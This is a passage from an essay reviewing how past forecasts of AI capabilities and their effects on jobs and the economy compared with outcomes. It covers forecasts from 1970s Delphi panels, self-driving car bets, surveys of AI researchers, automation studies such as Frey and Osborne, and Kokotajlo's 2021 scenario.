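| Automatic medical diagnosis | About 1980 | MYCIN in the 1970s, for a few infections. First autonomous system with US approval in 2018 |
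| Universal game player | By 1980 | 2017, when AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi |
| Telephone order taker that understands speech | About 1980 | Small vocabularies in the 1990s, ordinary speech in the 2010s |
| Tutor near the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s | Conversational tutors from 2023, of disputed value |
| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed, as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Continuous dictation in 1997, human accuracy between 2016 and 2022 |

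The outcome dates are approximate and depend on how strictly one reads the descriptions. MYCIN, for instance, needed a doctor to type in the findings, while the 1974 product was supposed to take data directly from the patient. Still, machines that did a narrow job under controlled conditions arrived roughly on time, and those that had to follow speech or adapt to new tasks took thirty or forty years longer.

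The researchers knew why speech would be hard for computers. They explained that a computer must know a language to separate continuous speech into words. Their article ends with a list of unsolved problems, including a string of remarks about a car, a toy and a driveway in which the listener has to work out what each "it" refers to. Yet they reported a forecast of a dictation machine for the mid-1980s. A flaw they noticed in the survey may have contributed to this forecast. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and because true experts tended to be modest and novices generous, most people ended up as "moderately expert" with similar influence on the result.

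A prototype is also weak evidence of when a product will be in general use. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes a Delphi-type forecast by an international body of production engineers. Its median dates were 1980 for wide use of software that would automate and optimise every step in making a part, and 1985 for software that would do the same for entire factories. Robots with cameras appeared around 1980, but most factories in 1985 still relied on people to plan, supervise and assemble.

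### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

By the 1980s, researchers had largely stopped predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser found only three such forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match the brain's. Excitement had moved to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to a narrow problem.

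Expert systems did earn money. The computer maker DEC used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Enthusiasts expected these systems to go further, for example by pooling the knowledge of medical specialists to outdo any single doctor. A 1984 article in *Fortune* predicted that systems that routinely beat human experts would be much rarer than the publicity suggested, and would suit only a few specialised jobs. Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank told the magazine that the underlying techniques were twenty years old and had become practical only because computing was cheaper. That year the researcher Drew McDermott warned a conference that inflated expectations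 could end in an "AI winter". The market for the specialised computers that ran such programs collapsed in 1987.

In this case the sceptics were right within three years. They were judging the limits of a method they had worked with. Some of them also wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1960s, when the field lost its funding because of failed promises.

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would hold conversations, translate and interpret pictures. In response, the United States formed a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. By 1992 the project had built working parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, but they could not converse or translate in any general way. Its planners correctly predicted that AI would need a great deal of parallel computing, but they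 expected the computers to run logical rules. The systems that eventually met the project's goals learned from large amounts of text instead.

### Self-driving cars

In 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee bet another journalist, Ryan Avent, $500 on what self-driving cars would be able to do when Avent's infant daughter turned sixteen, in 2026. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent would win if a person without a licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The service had to be on general sale, and nobody could help guide the car, from inside or remotely.

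Lee gave four reasons for doubt. Cars could not yet cope with fog, rain and ice. The step from prototype to product usually takes longer than people expect. Carmakers would face larger lawsuits than human drivers do, and regulators would fear the backlash after a fatal crash more than they valued the lives saved. He thought engineers and lawmakers would have to solve their problems one after the other, and that sixteen years was too short for that.

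*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee won the bet, which came due in March 2026. His general forecast, that consumers would not have self-driving cars before the 2030s, was less accurate. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, began selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and operated in five American cities by the end of 2025. Avent would have won a bet about a trip across San Francisco in a car with nobody at the wheel. Lee had also guessed that an authoritarian Asian state such as China or Singapore would be the first to have self-driving cars. The United States was first, but China caught up. Fortune (2026) counts at least ten cities in each country that allow commercial service, and DSHR's Blog (2025) puts the Chinese company Baidu at about 84,000 rides a week with no safety driver.

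The industry's own forecasts did far worse. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, collected twenty that executives had made by 2017. He reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that eighteen had fallen due and that none had come true, even late. Elon Musk named several dates for full autonomy at Tesla between 2015 and 2019, and all passed without it. Executives were trying to attract investors and customers, and Brooks chose prominent claims, so the list is a poor sample of expert opinion. Still, it shows that knowledge of the technology does little to prevent errors by forecasters who have a reason to be optimistic.

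Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018, many of them in the form "no earlier than". He said no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not count his prediction as simply wrong, because the cars call on remote staff when they are stuck. This reliance caused problems on the day of a power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions.

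Brooks considers his predictions a little too optimistic overall, but they have held up much better than the executives'. The form of his predictions helps, because a "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event comes early. Someone who expects everything to be slow can therefore be right for decades without saying when anything will happen. Lee took more risk because his bet had a date on which one side had to lose.

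### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 answered. She repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with new people. Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The table gives a selection, with two outcomes updated.

| Milestone | Median, 2016 survey | Median, 2022 survey | First happened |
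|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
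| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

In 2023 the older survey's predictions looked very accurate. Six milestones had come earlier than its medians and six later, and only *Angry Birds* fell outside the researchers' 90% range. The newer survey's predictions looked much too late. Nine milestones had come earlier than its medians and none later, with eight of the nine arriving before the 90% range began. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

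Alexander suggests that the researchers' dates reflected how hard each task sounded. If a task sounded feasible, they predicted it would be done in a few years, whichever year they were asked. The median date moved three years later between surveys held six years apart, so the answers seem to have depended about equally on a fixed calendar date and a fixed distance from the present. If so, the 2016 survey succeeded partly by luck, because the dates given for several tasks that sounded moderately hard happened to coincide with improvements in language models.

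The wording of the question also strongly affected the answers. In 2016 the median was 2061 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when it was about automating every occupation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Their dates for several nearer milestones had moved earlier. In the 2023 round, which reached nearly 2,800 researchers, the date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

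Forecasts about professions are only now reaching their predicted dates. According to *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to drive trucks better than people by 2027, write bestselling books by 2049 and work as surgeons by 2053. Grace regards such guesses as weak evidence.

Experts also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

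### Dates, difficulty and route

Almost all the abilities in these forecasts have arrived or are arriving, but usually not when forecasters expected. The table compares the expected and actual waits.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic translator (RAND, 1964) | At most 11 years | About 52 years | About 5 |
| Universal game player (1974) | 6 years | 43 years | About 7 |
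| Dictation typewriter (1974) | 11 years | 42–48 years | About 4 |
| Top Putnam competitor (2016) | 35 years | 9 years | About ¼ |
| Publishable theorems (2016) | 50 years | 10 years | About ⅕ |

Simon's chess forecast, which was off by a factor of four, fits the upper rows. The lower rows leave out abilities that machines did not yet have, such as folding laundry as well as the best people, so they exaggerate how often the 2016 researchers' predicted dates were too late. Still, people often conclude from the 1960s that AI experts are always too optimistic, and correcting for this in 2016 by multiplying every predicted wait by four would have put publishable theorems in 2216.

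Forecasters have also been poor at ranking tasks by difficulty. Alexander calculated a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them. They expected the *Angry Birds* milestone soonest. Hans Moravec had given part of the reason in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them, and seeing and walking feel effortless. Moravec's observation would have improved RAND's list, which puts household robots before a machine that passes IQ tests. But it would not have led forecasters to put simple video games after poker, so it explains only some of the errors.

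The third kind of error concerns method. Experts usually predicted when machines would gain an ability by imagining how they would build it, and the ability then came from another method. The 1974 panel expected to program a machine to understand language, and the Fifth Generation's planners expected logical rules to provide that understanding. Forecasters who know the obstacles to the expected method can predict too late a date, as the chess programmer Robert Hyatt did, and those who ignore the obstacles can predict one that is too early. Dreyfus avoided both errors when he claimed only that a particular method would not work.

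In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would appear no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the key paper. Language models became that big thing in 2023, and the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind them, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks based his prediction on how long research ideas usually take to spread. He says he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the date.

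## Predictions of effects on work and society

### The automation debate of the 1960s

By early 1964, US unemployment had been above 5% for most of the previous six years, and many people blamed machines. That March the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to make production almost unlimited while needing less and less human labour. It wrote that if cybernation also spread through services, private industry would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

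The committee backed this forecast with statistics. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average, and the committee expected it to rise faster still. Unemployment had not fallen below 5.5% in the 1960s. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, the committee credited only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts.

Johnson signed a law setting up a commission on the subject in August 1964. Unemployment was then about 5.0%, and it had fallen to 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Its argument starts from simple arithmetic. Unemployment stays level only if output grows as fast as the labour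 force and output per hour together, less any fall in working hours. For the next decade that meant roughly

2.8% + 1.9% − 0.4% = 4.3% a year

Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have stopped unemployment from rising. From 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell.

The committee and the commission had nearly the same figures for productivity and unemployment. They disagreed about whether demand could grow fast enough to employ everyone, which no one could determine from productivity trends.

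The commission also asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to project employment in 1975. The Bureau extended recent trends and adjusted them for technologies that analysts already expected. The table compares some of its projections with later official statistics.

| | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | 70.4 million | 88.7 million | 85.8 million |
| Manufacturing jobs | 17.3 million | 19.7 million | 18.3 million |
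| Government jobs | 9.6 million | 14.8 million | 14.7 million |
| White-collar share of workers | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Farm share of workers | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The actual total leaves out workers aged 14 and 15, whom the earlier figures include, so the error was smaller than it looks. These are good forecasts for eleven years ahead, and they came mostly from extrapolation. The mix of jobs in a large economy changes slowly, and the Bureau didn't have to say which machines would cause the changes. It did not forecast unemployment. The commission told it to assume that governments would keep demand growing, and the Bureau used an unemployment rate of 3%. The actual rate in 1975, during a recession, was 8.5%.

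The committee's forecast failed quickly, as private employers added about 9.5 million jobs between 1964 and 1969. Over the longer run, total US employment rose from about 70 million to about 170 million in 2024, according to the Bureau's figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2025). Productivity growth, which the committee expected to speed up, fell by about half after 1973. The committee was partly right that people would give up looking for work. The share of men who had or were looking for a job fell from 81% in 1964 to about 68% in 2024, partly because the population aged. But so many women took jobs that the overall share rose until 2000.

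In 1960, Herbert Simon predicted that people would keep rough physical work and face-to-face services because machines had the smallest advantage there. His forecast had no statistics behind it but did better. Construction had 5.3% of US payroll jobs in 1964 and about the same share in 2024, while manufacturing's share fell from 30% to 8%. Health care and social assistance now employ more than 22 million people.

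Simon's rule was a poor guide to office work, though. Computers were best at routine clerical tasks, yet clerical workers grew from 15% of the workforce in 1964 to about 18% in 1980, the end of his twenty-year forecast period. Computers made records cheaper to keep, and companies responded by keeping many more.

### A model of the whole economy

Wassily Leontief won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973 for input-output analysis, which tracks what each industry buys from the others. In a 1982 *Scientific American* article, described in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that computers and mechanisation were displacing workers and that the economy could suffer when those workers had less to spend. He then built a model to measure the effect and published the results with Faye Duchin as *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986).

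In its simplest form, an input-output model starts from a table *A* of how much each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar's worth of goods. If *y* is what final customers buy, total output *x* must cover both those purchases and the industries' purchases from one another:

x = Ax + y, so x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

The model calculates the number of jobs in each occupation by multiplying each industry's output by the workers it needs per dollar of output. Its advantage is that it counts indirect effects. A bank that installs computers needs fewer clerks, but the computer maker needs more engineers and buys more parts.

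Leontief and Duchin changed the table to represent industries adopting robots, office computers and other machines at different speeds. Under their fastest scenario, the United States would need over 20 million (11.7%) fewer workers in 2000 than if technology had stood still from 1980. The calculation held constant the goods and services people bought, so it was not a forecast of 20 million unemployed. In a real economy, automation can lower prices and raise incomes, and people then buy more. According to the publisher's summary, Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed the transition well. Unemployment in 2000 was 4.0%.

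Their forecasts for occupations had mixed results. The fast scenario projected that clerical workers would fall from about 18% of the workforce in 1978 to 11% in 2000, and the actual share in 2000 was about 14%. It projected that professionals would rise to nearly 20%, which was close to the actual share. It also projected that managers would fall from 9.5% to about 7%, but their share rose to nearly 15%. These comparisons are rough because the government reorganised its job categories in the 1980s, but managers' share rose even allowing for that change. Although the model's arithmetic was exact, its inputs included guesses about how many managers a computerised company would want.

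### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The most quoted modern figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers at a workshop to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing those they felt most sure about. They then took nine ratings of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it needed, from a US government database of job descriptions. A statistical model learned how these ratings related to the labels and assigned each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7. The model therefore extended expert opinion about 70 occupations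 to the other 632, without using any data on how fast companies had automated work.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, based on whether computers could technically do them. It did not predict that those jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs companies would actually automate, and their calculation left out wages, regulation and new kinds of work.

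Later researchers questioned even the technical estimate. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used surveys of what individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. They estimated 9% for the United States, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%. The gap came from this change in method, since they accepted much of Frey and Osborne's view of what machines could do. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% risk, but only about a quarter of those clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

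A 2022 retrospective by Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics found little sign that job losses had sped up in occupations described as at risk. Total US employment grew by 13% between 2014 and 2024. This evidence counts against predictions of mass unemployment by now that were based on the 47% estimate. It can't refute the estimate, which was about what is technically possible, and the two decades don't end until 2033.

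Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to check. In 2013 they put the risk of automation at 88% for construction labourers and about 4% for application software developers. By 2026 AI wrote a large share of new software, and there were more construction labourers than in 2013. Their experts had judged what machines could do with the methods of 2013, and language models later reversed much of the ranking. Simon's 1960 rule was more accurate for construction labourers than Frey and Osborne's model.

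### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast was stronger than Frey and Osborne's because he singled out one occupation and told people what to do.

The ten years have passed. According to the economist Christoph Herpfer, cited in Fortune (2026), the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 10% over the decade, and the country has a huge shortage of them. The US population grew by about 6% in that time, so the number of radiologists per person rose only slightly. But since hospitals can't find enough radiologists, the headcount understates the demand for them.

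Hinton was partly right about the technology. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29% more breast cancers than the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, and required 44% fewer readings. But the trial covered only one kind of image, and radiologists still made the decisions. US regulators have approved hundreds of AI tools for radiology, nearly all to help a doctor who remains responsible for the diagnosis.

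Reading images is also only part of the job. Radiologists advise other doctors, supervise scans, perform procedures and talk to patients. One study of three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If a task takes a share *s* of working time and a machine makes it *k* times faster, each worker can handle

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as much work. With *s* at 0.36, doubling the speed of reading raises a radiologist's output by 22%. Even instant reading would raise it by only 56%, as long as the other work grew with the number of scans. If demand for scans grows by 3% a year, it absorbs the 22% in less than seven years.

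Reading images faster can also raise demand for radiologists. In an interview by 冯 (2026) for the Chinese business press, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, the economist Ilian Mihov says that hospitals want more radiologists because those who use AI can handle far more images. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues more generally that automating some tasks raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, so looking only at what machines replace misses part of the effect on work.

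Autor's best-known example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers rose slightly, because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time selling services. Autor could not include the later decline, when customers moved to banking by phone, banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell by more than a third. Automating one of a worker's tasks can preserve the job for decades, and a different technology can later make the job unnecessary.

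AI could replace radiologists if it learns the rest of their work. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Following his advice to stop training radiologists would still have done harm. Training takes five years after medical school, so a country that stopped in 2016 would have had no new radiologists since about 2021.

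### Jobs in 2026

Customer support looks more vulnerable than radiology, because much of the work is answering routine questions in text or speech. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasted that forecast with the continued growth of outsourcing in the Philippines, a centre of the industry.

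*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the past eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before them. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs followed the same path as other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then, other office jobs have kept growing while call-centre jobs have stalled or shrunk.

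This timing is the best evidence that AI is responsible, although companies could also have moved support to websites and apps for other reasons. Altman was right about the direction, but a 5.3% fall in under three years is far from "totally gone". In the United States, the number of customer service representatives has fallen 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Between 30% and 45% of contact-centre staff leave each year, so employers can cut jobs at this rate by leaving some vacancies unfilled.

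Economists see a similar pattern among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022. They found no widespread job loss. Employment rose by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

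Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mostly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Older workers show no comparable gap.

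Three results weaken the case that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and make no forecast from them.

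*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a study from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, uses extrapolation to measure AI's effect on employment. It extends the 2005–2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment and finds that actual employment is 1.5 million jobs, or about 4.5%, below the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall measures AI's effect only if white-collar jobs would have kept growing at the old rate without AI. Irwin and Brown name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

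### Productivity and company output

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should rise quickly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, finds signs of a productivity gain that are "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, but that effect comes from spending on AI, not from using it. According to 冯, he had guessed in July that AI contributed about half a percentage point in total to productivity growth since 2019. Productivity grew by about 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in all, so AI's share would be roughly one-thirtieth.

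In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think that the recent rise in productivity mostly reflects factors older than generative AI, though they expect AI to have large effects later. Mihov found that the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from using labour and equipment more efficiently, and that efficiency by this measure fell in 2026.

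Forecasts of the long-run effect differ by much more than these estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest in 2024, and the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, quotes his view that very large gains are hard to arrive at. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks by value, that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut the total cost of these tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives

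0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0065

or a gain of about 0.65% over a decade. If companies could automate 80% of the affected tasks and save 40% of the cost, the same formula would give 6.4%, about ten times as much. Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023 and 2024, and a forecaster who expects task lengths to keep growing would choose higher ones.

Furman's preferred forecast is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, well below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After ten years, output per hour would be 28% higher at 2.5% and 159% higher at 10%. He thinks most companies hardly use AI yet, and that some are less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use it. Perhaps a tenth have made large gains.

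Studies of companies find the same gap between use and results. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on how businesses use ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, points to a table that shows no statistically significant link between revenue per employee and how much employees use AI, after controlling for other factors. But the revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI made any company richer, only whether richer companies use it more heavily.

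The American executives surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported productivity gains from AI and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This is one reason a forecaster can't conclude that AI will remove jobs just because it saves time.

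### Why trends give little help with social effects

Chip makers had measured their progress for decades before anyone needed to forecast it. Generative AI has been in wide use for only four years, and those years also included the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a sharp rise in interest rates. A trend line fitted to four years of employment data cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of these other changes.

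Social trends also depend on decisions people make partly in response to forecasts. In a Canadian survey published in 2019, about one in six medical students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI would stop them. If enough students avoid a job because it is forecast to vanish, they can create a shortage of workers. Companies react to forecasts too. Mihov thinks big technology firms that blame AI for layoffs are using it as an excuse for having hired too many people. If so, announcements of AI job losses are unreliable evidence.

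Laws prevent some changes and make others sudden. A hospital may have software that reads scans well and still need a doctor's signature. A single rule change could remove that requirement, and trends in the software's accuracy can't be used to predict when that would happen.

### How fast AI spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve in months, but products take longer because developers have to make them reliable, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Companies then have to retrain staff, reorganise work and settle who is responsible for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades,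 even if the models keep improving quickly.

Electric power is the usual precedent. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920 and the switch was not complete until the 1940s. The economist Paul David explained the delay. Factory owners at first put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work.

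The 1966 commission had collected similar evidence. In a sample of twelve innovations in four industries, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that an invention took an average of about 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and that it then took from one to 15 more years before half the firms in the industry had adopted it. Another study found that consumer products were developed nearly twice as fast as industrial ones.

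People who expect faster effects reply that AI needs none of the new wiring or buildings that electricity did. Anyone with a phone can use it, and workers can start before their employers have a plan. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. The transformer took five years to get from a research paper to ChatGPT, against Mansfield's average of 14. Half of the Texas firms were using AI within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, near the fast end of Mansfield's range.

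"Using AI" can mean very different things, however. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau's survey put adoption among American firms at about 18% at the end of 2025. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a figure of 69% from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, taken between November 2025 and January 2026. One reason for the difference is that most firms are tiny, and the Census figure gives a two-person shop the same weight as a large company. Forecasters starting from these two numbers could get very different dates for when AI will be everywhere.

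Narayanan and Kapoor had also anticipated the point about speed, arguing that counting users exaggerates adoption because many people use AI only occasionally. Suppose half of all workers use it for a tenth of their hours and save 30% of the time in those hours. The total saving is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.5% of all working hours, and some of that will go on longer breaks or extra checking. Adoption can therefore be rapid while productivity gains are small, and the economic effect could multiply several times even if the number of users stopped growing.

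The reply is stronger for companies that can reorganise quickly. Anthropic's staff build the models, use them the same day and work mostly on code that a program can check, and METR found a large speed-up there by October 2026. A hospital or a government office has none of these advantages. The two sides differ mainly on whether AI can shorten the slow part by writing the software and redesigning the procedures that each employer needs, which adoption surveys do not measure. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

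## Written scenarios and how they fared

A forecast of jobs or test scores usually covers one thing. A scenario connects many such forecasts in a story, so its writer has to decide how better AI, company revenue, public opinion and government policy would affect one another. People first used scenarios for planning, and only later wrote them to be checked against events.

### Scenarios as planning tools

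Herman Kahn brought scenarios into military planning at RAND in the 1950s, when he wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Planners had no data from such a war, and he wanted them to face decisions they preferred not to think about. In *The Year 2000*, he and Anthony Wiener described a "standard world" in which existing trends continued without surprises, then varied it to produce several others.

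Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the method in the early 1970s. Demand for cheap oil had grown steadily for two decades, and managers planned as though that growth would continue. Wack's team asked what the producing countries wanted and concluded that some had little reason to raise output further because they already earned more than they could spend. In 1972 the team showed managers several scenarios, including one in which the price of oil rose sharply. The price roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, and business historians usually credit Shell with adjusting faster than its rivals.

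Wack presented futures that contradicted one another, so at most one of them could come true. Their purpose was to make managers consider more possibilities and prepare for them, so the ones that didn't happen were not failed forecasts. But this makes planning scenarios nearly impossible to score. Since 2021, some AI forecasters have instead written a single story with dates and numbers, and invited readers to check it.

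### "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021, fifteen months before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then wrote each later year as if the previous ones had happened as described. The table gives some of his main predictions.

| Year | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
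|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots that are fun but erratic, and that intellectuals consider shallow | ChatGPT came out in November |
| 2023 | Training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue that could repay them within a year or so | Costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year |
| 2024 | No much larger models, fading hype, an easing chip shortage, a US–China fight over chips and a flood of AI propaganda | The chip fight had begun in 2022, the shortage and the hype continued, and the flood did not come |
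| 2025 | Models that work for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating parts, and play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Reasoning models and agents spread. An AI had matched strong Diplomacy players in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants that do useful work, hundreds of millions of chatbot users, and an internet split into ideological territories | Assistants became useful and chatbots had more than a billion users, but the internet did not split in this way |

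Kokotajlo used both trend extrapolation and qualitative prediction. He started from the projection of training costs in Cotra's 2020 report and assumed that costs would fall about 50% faster. In a later comment he called such trends the skeleton of the story. But he could not have learned from any trend line that models would write notes to themselves before answering, or that several would work together and check one another. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had asked what the obvious next step would be once a model could predict text well. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

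*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracted the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scored each for correctness, on Arb Research's 0-to-2 scale, and for difficulty, on a 1-to-5 scale. A difficulty of 1 means that people already knew the prediction, 2 that experts agreed on it, 3 that it was speculative but on trend, 4 that it was above trend or unusually detailed, and 5 that there was no trend to go by.

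| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of the predictions evaluated, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The evaluation reports an average correctness of 1.43, but its counts give 1.34. Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 in Arb's study, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

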